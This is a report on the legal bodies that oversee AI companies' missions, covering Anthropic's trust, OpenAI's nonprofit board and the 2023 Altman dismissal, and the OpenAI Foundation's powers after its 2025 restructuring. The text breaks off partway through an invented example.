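# Trusts, foundations and boards that control AI companies' missions: how they drift from their mandate and how to check them

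## What these bodies are and what powers they hold

Some companies have given another organisation power over them to hold them to a public mission. The two best-known examples in artificial intelligence are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The idea is older than AI. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

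In this report, an oversight body is a trust, foundation or board that can appoint or remove a company's directors, or block its decisions, for the sake of the company's mission. The people who sit on it are its overseers. The body's mandate is the purpose that the law or its founding documents require it to serve.

Founders set up such a body because they doubt that ordinary business incentives or their own successors will protect the mission. But the overseers, who are usually few, may grow close to the executives they watch, leave their powers unused, or lose those powers to a stockholder vote. No one is then protecting the mission, and the people it was meant to benefit, often the public, may have no right to sue over it.

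### Who controls an ordinary company

Stockholders own a company's shares and elect its board of directors. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires the managers and runs the business. Anthropic describes a similar structure in the post that introduced its trust, and adds that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors.

Stockholders have no right to run the business themselves, as a corporate law text on Open Casebook explains. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. The charter exception lets founders of mission-bound companies write an outside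 body's powers into that document.

Directors are fiduciaries, who hold power for someone else's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware explainer, describes two duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first and requires them to seek the lawful and ethical course that will serve stockholders best. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. But when most of the board has a conflicting interest in a deal, the directors must generally show that it was entirely fair to the corporation.

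Directors without such conflicts therefore have a good deal of freedom, but investors can replace them. In young technology companies those investors are often few and powerful. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms ask for board seats in return for funding and, once they control the board, can influence who runs the company. They cite a lawsuit over the startup NetScaler, in which one venture firm had come to own 60 percent of the company and the founder was left with 3 percent, so the founder's good intentions alone could not have protected a mission.

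### Three legal forms for a mission

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. This standard is easy to meet, because a director's decision about that balance satisfies it if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Directors owe no duty to people merely because the named benefit is intended to help them.

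Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Stockholders in an unlisted company worth $100 billion would therefore need a $2 billion stake to sue, while those in a listed company of the same value would need only $2 million. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not report to the public unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic, itself a PBC, said it added a trust because the PBC form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

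A nonprofit corporation has directors but no stockholders, and nobody may take its profits. When a nonprofit holds the controlling shares of a business, the nonprofit's directors vote those shares and so decide who sits on the business's board. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* sets out the rules in the state where OpenAI is based. A charity's assets are permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes, and its directors cannot take them back if they change their minds. (California's name for a charity of this kind is also "public benefit corporation", which has nothing to do with Delaware's for-profit PBC.)

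A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, is the main enforcer of a nonprofit's purpose. California Government Code § 12598 (2026) gives that office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The office can seek to recover money, remove directors or dissolve the charity. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code also allows suits by the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a property or contract interest in the assets, and any "relator", a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission. It does not list ordinary members of the public who stand to benefit from the charity.

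The attorney general focuses mostly on money. According to the California Department of Justice, its charity lawyers generally stay out of internal board disputes and policy disagreements unless a complaint also points to a significant loss of charitable assets. An audit can take from six months to a few years. Such an office would probably find it hard to act against a nonprofit whose overseers protected its assets but stopped caring about its mission.

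In a trust, trustees hold property and must manage it for someone else. Usually there are named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees fail in this duty. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no such beneficiaries, so the law has to give someone else the right to sue. In Delaware that person is the "enforcer", a term that the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* added to the statute in August 2025. The trust's terms can name an enforcer. If they do not, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's trust and company disputes, can appoint one. A separate provision of the Delaware Code (2025) also lets the person who created the trust sue or name others to do so.

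These rules give the public little power to enforce a trust. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, a person who asks the court to appoint or remove an enforcer needs an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. A trust for the benefit of humanity can therefore leave nearly everyone without standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In Anthropic's case, the company and certain groups of its larger, longer-term stockholders can enforce the trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust.

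### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The legal form settles who can enforce the purpose. What the overseers can do about the company depends on the particular powers they hold.

| Power | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Overseers can put their view to directors and executives | Nobody has to follow it |
| Receiving information | Overseers can learn of plans and risks, sometimes in advance | They cannot stop what they learn about |
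| Electing some directors | People whom the overseers chose can speak and vote on the board | The other directors can outvote them |
| Electing a majority | Overseers decide who controls the board and, through it, who can replace the chief executive | They cannot take the board's decisions themselves |
| Vetoing a decision | Overseers can stop a specified act at once | They cannot start anything, or stop acts outside the veto's terms |
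| Dismissing the chief executive | Overseers can remove the person who runs the company | They cannot make staff and investors accept it |

This ranking is based on how directly each power affects a decision. But over ten years, lasting control of a board's majority may well matter more than a narrow veto.

Legal details can limit or expand a body's powers. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues note that the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. The Delaware Code lets a board delegate most of its work to a committee, which may exclude a minority director. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so directors who hold most of the seats may not have most of the votes.

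Venture investors often negotiate for a veto over major corporate actions, as Fan and Nguyen point out, and an oversight body could hold the same kind of right for a different reason. The power to dismiss a chief executive normally belongs to the board. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, a press account of the company's 2026 filing for a stock market listing.

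### An invented example: a launch next week

Larkspur, an imaginary Delaware company, has five directors, and a trust elects three of them. The trustees learn that Larkspur will release a new AI model in seven days and that two of its engineers think the safety tests are incomplete. The trustees can remove and replace their three directors, but they have no veto.

The trustees telephone the three directors, who reply that the chief executive has told them the tests went well. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers report. The trustees also cannot order the directors to vote against the launch, because directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders and must use their own judgment.

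The trustees can then remove all three. Under the Delaware Code, the class of shares that elects a director can also remove that director without cause, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the default rule requires cause. But the trustees now need three replacements who will join at a few days' notice, and the new directors must inform themselves before they vote. They must also hold a meeting, with whatever notice Larkspur's bylaws require, because acting without one ordinarily requires the consent of every director, including the two whom the trust did not elect. If everything goes smoothly, three of the five directors vote on Sunday night to postpone the launch. If finding replacements takes three weeks, customers will already have been using the model for two weeks.

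The trustees may seldom need to go so far, because directors who know that the trust can replace them have a reason to take its concerns seriously before a launch is scheduled. Anthropic expects its own trust to work roughly this way. It expects the board to make the decisions, with accountability to the trust shaping how it makes them, and does not expect the trustees to step into day-to-day matters. This depends on directors believing that the trustees are watching and would act.

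### Drift, capture, disuse and override

Drift is an oversight body's lasting departure from its mandate when the mandate itself has not been changed in a justified and authorised way. A single bad decision does not count as drift.

Capture is a kind of drift in which overseers come to serve the people they are meant to check. For example, trustees might approve whatever the chief executive proposes because they admire the company or owe their seats to it.

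Disuse is a form of drift in which overseers hold a power on paper but do not use it when the mandate requires them to. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the mandate required action. A trust that has never removed a director may be neglecting its duty, or it may have had no reason to remove one.

An override is a rule that lets others, such as stockholders or founders, amend, suspend or remove the body's powers. It can be the only remedy against overseers who have done wrong, but it can also be used against those who have not. Anthropic's arrangement has from the start allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe that protects stockholders. Whether an override is a safeguard or a loophole depends on who can gather the votes and for what purpose.

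### Four questions for every case

The founders or the company usually choose the first overseers. After that, the body is often self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose their successors. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since had the power to elect their successors to one-year terms. Self-perpetuation keeps investors from packing the body, but it also lets poor overseers choose more people like themselves. The California Department of Justice warns charities that directors can become entrenched and suggests considering term limits.

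*Who can remove or override the overseers?* If nobody can, they answer only to each other and perhaps to a court. If the company's executives can do it easily, the overseers keep their powers only as long as the executives don't object to how they use them.

Most California charities must file annual reports with the state, which keeps a searchable public registry. The section of Delaware law that authorises purpose trusts contains no comparable duty to report to the public. Without some record of what the overseers considered and decided, outsiders can hardly tell whether overseers who didn't intervene chose not to or neglected their duties.

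The outside party that can enforce the mandate may be an attorney general, an enforcer or a group of stockholders, or there may be none. Outsiders often depend on insiders to learn that something has gone wrong. For this reason, the California Department of Justice accepts anonymous complaints. It reports that many complaints about financial abuse come from charities' own directors, officers and employees, who fear for their positions.

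## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so on 17 November 2023. He returned five days later, as three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The witnesses testified under oath, but GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

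### A nonprofit in control of a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and staff could earn returns only up to a limit, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

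When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, it said the subsidiary's primary duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, which sets out how OpenAI intends to pursue its mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that this duty came first. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. This arrangement lasted until OpenAI restructured in 2025.

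Investors had no seats on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who sat there, and its directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits.

Microsoft had other kinds of influence. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and had put in about $13 billion by 2023. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, "Major Decisions" needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the partners' capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto over decisions such as changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The board did not seek Microsoft's approval before it dismissed Altman.

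The cap was also looser than its name suggests. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded, and the cap did not limit that income.

### Six directors and a possible majority

Under the nonprofit's bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press account from the week of the crisis.

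By November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the latter three held equity in OpenAI.

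The board had shrunk to six directors by the time it dismissed Altman. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, he recalled "a sequence of rapid departures from the board" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but did not think it feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. After the departures, the three independent directors needed only one insider to form a majority of four, and Sutskever was willing to join them.

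The board had therefore always had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but could realistically use it only after several seats had fallen empty. No succession rule had produced the majority for dismissing him, and one or two new appointments, or the removal of a single independent director, could just as easily have ended it. In October 2023 Toner, one of the independent directors, published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he talked with Altman about asking her to leave the board and at one point supported the idea.

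The independent directors already had reason to think they were not getting the information they needed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner and McCauley found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner testified that she was used to the board not being well informed, but thought the episode showed that the company had inadequate processes for decisions that affected the mission. Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about that launch.

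In the autumn of 2023 the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence for what he had been telling them about Altman, and he wrote a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

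### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive from the next day. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being dismissed.

The board told Altman of his dismissal at noon Pacific time and announced it immediately. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board explained its decision in a single paragraph and gave no examples. It wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within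 hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and several other researchers.

Fan and Nguyen, citing unnamed sources in the press, write that on Saturday the board already wanted Altman and Brockman back, under pressure from investors and employees. That evening Nadella texted Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wrote that the company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had not yet received.

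That weekend the board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the proposal but that the other directors, especially Toner, were "a lot more supportive". He did not know which side had suggested it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues.

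On Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board, according to Fan and Nguyen. They threatened to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They also wanted two new independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd. The signers included Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman, and Sutskever, who later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

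Many employees also had money at stake. They held equity in a company that investors had valued at more than $80 billion, as TIME noted, and a share sale that would have let them sell some of it was pending when the board dismissed Altman.

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives by text message while he negotiated his return. That night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for him to return as chief executive under a board made up of Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. By Wednesday 22 November Altman and Brockman had their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft, which previously had no role on the board, soon gained a non-voting observer.

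### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and on 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the firm's report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors and customers. They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond.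 They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's conclusion leaves open whether keeping Altman was the better choice for the mission, because a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The finding about product safety does not settle the question either. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them have lost their main source of information about safety, even if they are not worried about a particular product.

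The people behind the review also had an interest in its result. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the same settlement that brought Altman back, and their committee chose what to publish. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### Why a complete legal power failed

The board kept its legal power throughout. Four directors remained after the vote to dismiss Altman on 17 November, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still outvote him. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had any legal means of removing them, so they could have stayed on and refused to reinstate Altman.

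But the directors might soon have been in charge of a company with hardly any employees. OpenAI's value came mostly from its researchers' skill and the models they had built, along with Microsoft's computers and money. The researchers were free to leave, and Microsoft already had rights to much of the technology. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy* quotes Nadella's remark, from his questioning at the trial, that if OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft had "the data, IP rights, and all the capability".

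An employee who resigns alone gives up salary and shares and may change nothing. But Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff and was prepared to match their unvested equity, so they could, with little risk, sign the letter threatening to leave. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them all was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Nobody can know how many would have left. The directors didn't know either when they had to decide, and they risked losing the company if they guessed wrong.

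The directors had also given outsiders little reason to take their side. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candour. The directors had Sutskever's memo, but it was poor material for a public defence. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One passage concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go through a safety review, but Sutskever admitted he did not know whether it had gone through one, or which side Altman had taken. He had relied on Murati's account, and by Monday she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

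The directors had arranged little support before dismissing Altman. They gave Murati less than a day's notice and apparently had no firm commitment from her or other senior staff. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes Nadella's reaction as "surprises are bad".

The directors acted in secret because they believed that Altman would block them if he found out, and they had only the four votes they needed. Any executive or investor they consulted could have warned him. Another board in their place would also need support after a dismissal from people it could not safely tell beforehand. The directors could have reduced this problem, though not removed it, by having an outside law firm quietly test the evidence and by finding a successor who agreed to stay through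 a revolt. They would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the pending share sale.

Some witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad legal advice for how the board acted. Governance specialists quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause.

### Did the board do its duty or misjudge?

Some people think the directors did what their mandate required and were defeated by financial interests. Toner and McCauley drew roughly that lesson, writing in 2024 that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits and that governments had to play an active role.

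The later testimony supports the directors' complaint about Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner cited a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati, who had worked for Altman's return, testified that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest. The witnesses against him had either voted for his removal or helped with the case for it, but they had worked closely with him and their accounts broadly agree.

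Musk's lawyers called Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, who testified that a board could not accept Altman's conduct if he had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) stresses that Schizer was assuming the facts that Musk's side hoped to prove. Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of this episode, so it is weak support for the dismissal.

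The other reading is that the directors blundered and that those who reversed the dismissal saved OpenAI. Nadella called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". Sutskever, one of the directors, said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry supports his account.

Critics also point to a meeting after the dismissal. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That position is coherent for a nonprofit whose mandate is to benefit humanity, because a company could become so dangerous that closing it would serve the mandate, though it would be absurd for a business that answers to stockholders. Sutskever agreed that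 this was possible in extreme circumstances but thought that OpenAI was nowhere near such circumstances in November 2023. The directors never publicly argued that it was in them.

The record supports the critics of how the directors dismissed Altman, but it does not show that they were wrong to want him gone. It gives even less support to the claim that reversing their decision was right. Altman returned because of the staff's threat to quit and Microsoft's offer to hire them, more than two weeks before anyone hired WilmerHale and before anyone had examined the evidence against him. When the new board endorsed his return in March 2024, the matter had been settled for months, and its members' own appointments depended on it.

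### Who chose the new overseers

The old board was in principle free to choose its successors, but in practice it had to find people Altman would accept, and Altman was asking Microsoft whom it would accept. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the text messages of 21 November, which the court released with most of the names visible. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, came up, Scott replied "strong strong no". Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too risky, and Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept the choice.

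Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Legally it could have, but the directors were negotiating under a threat that only Microsoft's offer made credible, so Microsoft's objections carried unusual weight. Asked why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

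The new board was still partly independent of Altman. He gave up his seat for a time, accepted an investigation, and had to work with D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. In March 2024 the board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. But most of the directors who had used the board's power to remove Altman had left.

| When | Directors | Voted to dismiss Altman |
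|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| After the vote | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 4 |
| After the reinstatement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 1 of 3 |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 1 of 7 |

Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, in the November messages, but they do not show whether this led to her election four months later. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings and regained a vote on who would join the body that oversaw him.

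## The OpenAI Foundation under its agreements with two attorneys general

In December 2024, nine months after Altman rejoined the nonprofit's board, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware and the nonprofit operates and holds assets in California.

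Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) presented this as the nonprofit board's own decision, reached after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

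When OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's right to everything above them. In return, the Foundation received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

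Each attorney general agreed not to object to the deal in return for commitments from OpenAI, but neither formally approved it. California's commitments are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Delaware's are in a "statement of no objection" dated the following day. The two lists are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy organisations, counts 20 commitments.

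### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation keeps these shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote in director elections, except for some acquisitions. The Foundation's board may, however, give up the Class N shares.

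Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot appoint directors, but they can sometimes remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation allows a two-thirds vote of stockholders to remove a director, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. A hostile takeover of the board is therefore unlikely, but investors could still remove a director whom nearly all of them opposed.

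On safety and security questions, the charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or anything else. On most other questions, they must strike the usual balance of a PBC. A director could not, for instance, justify skipping a safety test by pointing to the revenue from an earlier launch. The agreements do not define exactly what counts as a safety or security question. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other matters on which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

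The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. When it began in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It can now require safety measures, including halting a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to California's attorney general, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

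The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The chair is Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI introduced as head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and a specialist in AI safety.

Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board without also serving on the company's board. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and other services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

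Other terms keep the attorneys general informed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

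### What happens if OpenAI breaks a commitment

The memorandum sets no fines and does not say that the restructuring will be undone if OpenAI breaks a promise. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had hidden an important fact, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. But a court would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring, because OpenAI has since sold new investors billions of dollars in shares. It would more likely order OpenAI to keep the particular promise it had broken.

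California's agreement is with the nonprofit, and the company did not sign it as a separate party, so if the company breaks a safety commitment, Bonta's most direct course is to make the Foundation use its powers over the company. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary authority over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle step in if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

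The table lists who could act on a breach. The memorandum specifies no remedies, so the last column shows what a court or the Foundation could plausibly do under general law.

| Commitment | Who could act | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Foundation appoints company directors | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares; the attorneys general | A ruling that an appointment by anyone else is invalid |
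| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, as a stockholder and by removing directors; the attorneys general, mainly through the Foundation | New directors, or a court order against the decision |
| The SSC can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general | An order to stop or withdraw the release |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general | An order to appoint one |
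| OpenAI holds meetings and publishes an annual report | The attorneys general | An order to meet or publish |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | The attorneys general | An order that delays the change until the notice is complete |

An attorney general can easily prove that a director or report is missing. Proving that directors broke the mission-only rule is much harder, because it would take minutes, emails or a witness, and directors seldom write down that money swayed them. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to record its reasons when it makes each important decision, which would give them a record to examine.

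The 21 days' notice does not give the attorneys general a veto. An attorney general who objects to a proposed change has that time to study it, at the Foundation's expense, and must then persuade OpenAI or go to court. The 21 days begin only once the notice includes all the material facts.

### The same people on two boards

The Foundation is the first enforcer of most of these rules, but in early September 2026 nine of its ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. So when the Foundation's board decides whether to keep the company's directors, most of its members are judging themselves and their closest colleagues.

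OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a Foundation board without seats at the company might learn of its plans too late, as Toner and McCauley did with ChatGPT. But an overseer can have that information without a vote at the company, as Kolter's right to attend meetings and see the papers shows.

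In a September assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) lists six of the ten directors as also having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer of OpenAI, and so are the banks of David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a data-centre fund, and Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. The agreements require a majority of the company's board to be independent, but they let that board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgment.

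Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating business also signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Neither is improper, but both suggest how much the Foundation relies on the organisation it oversees. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

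Dismissing Altman has also become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis of the October 2025 bylaws by Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Under these bylaws, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The company had eight such directors in the summer of 2026, so six votes were needed.

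The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. If the Foundation's board acts by simple majority, an eleven-member board would need six votes to do this. Only two of its members are not also on the company's board now, so at least four votes would have to come from people who sit on both.

### An invented example: one release, two duties

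Okafor, a hypothetical director, sits on both boards. The company has finished a new model, and delaying it by a month would cost the company $500 million in sales.

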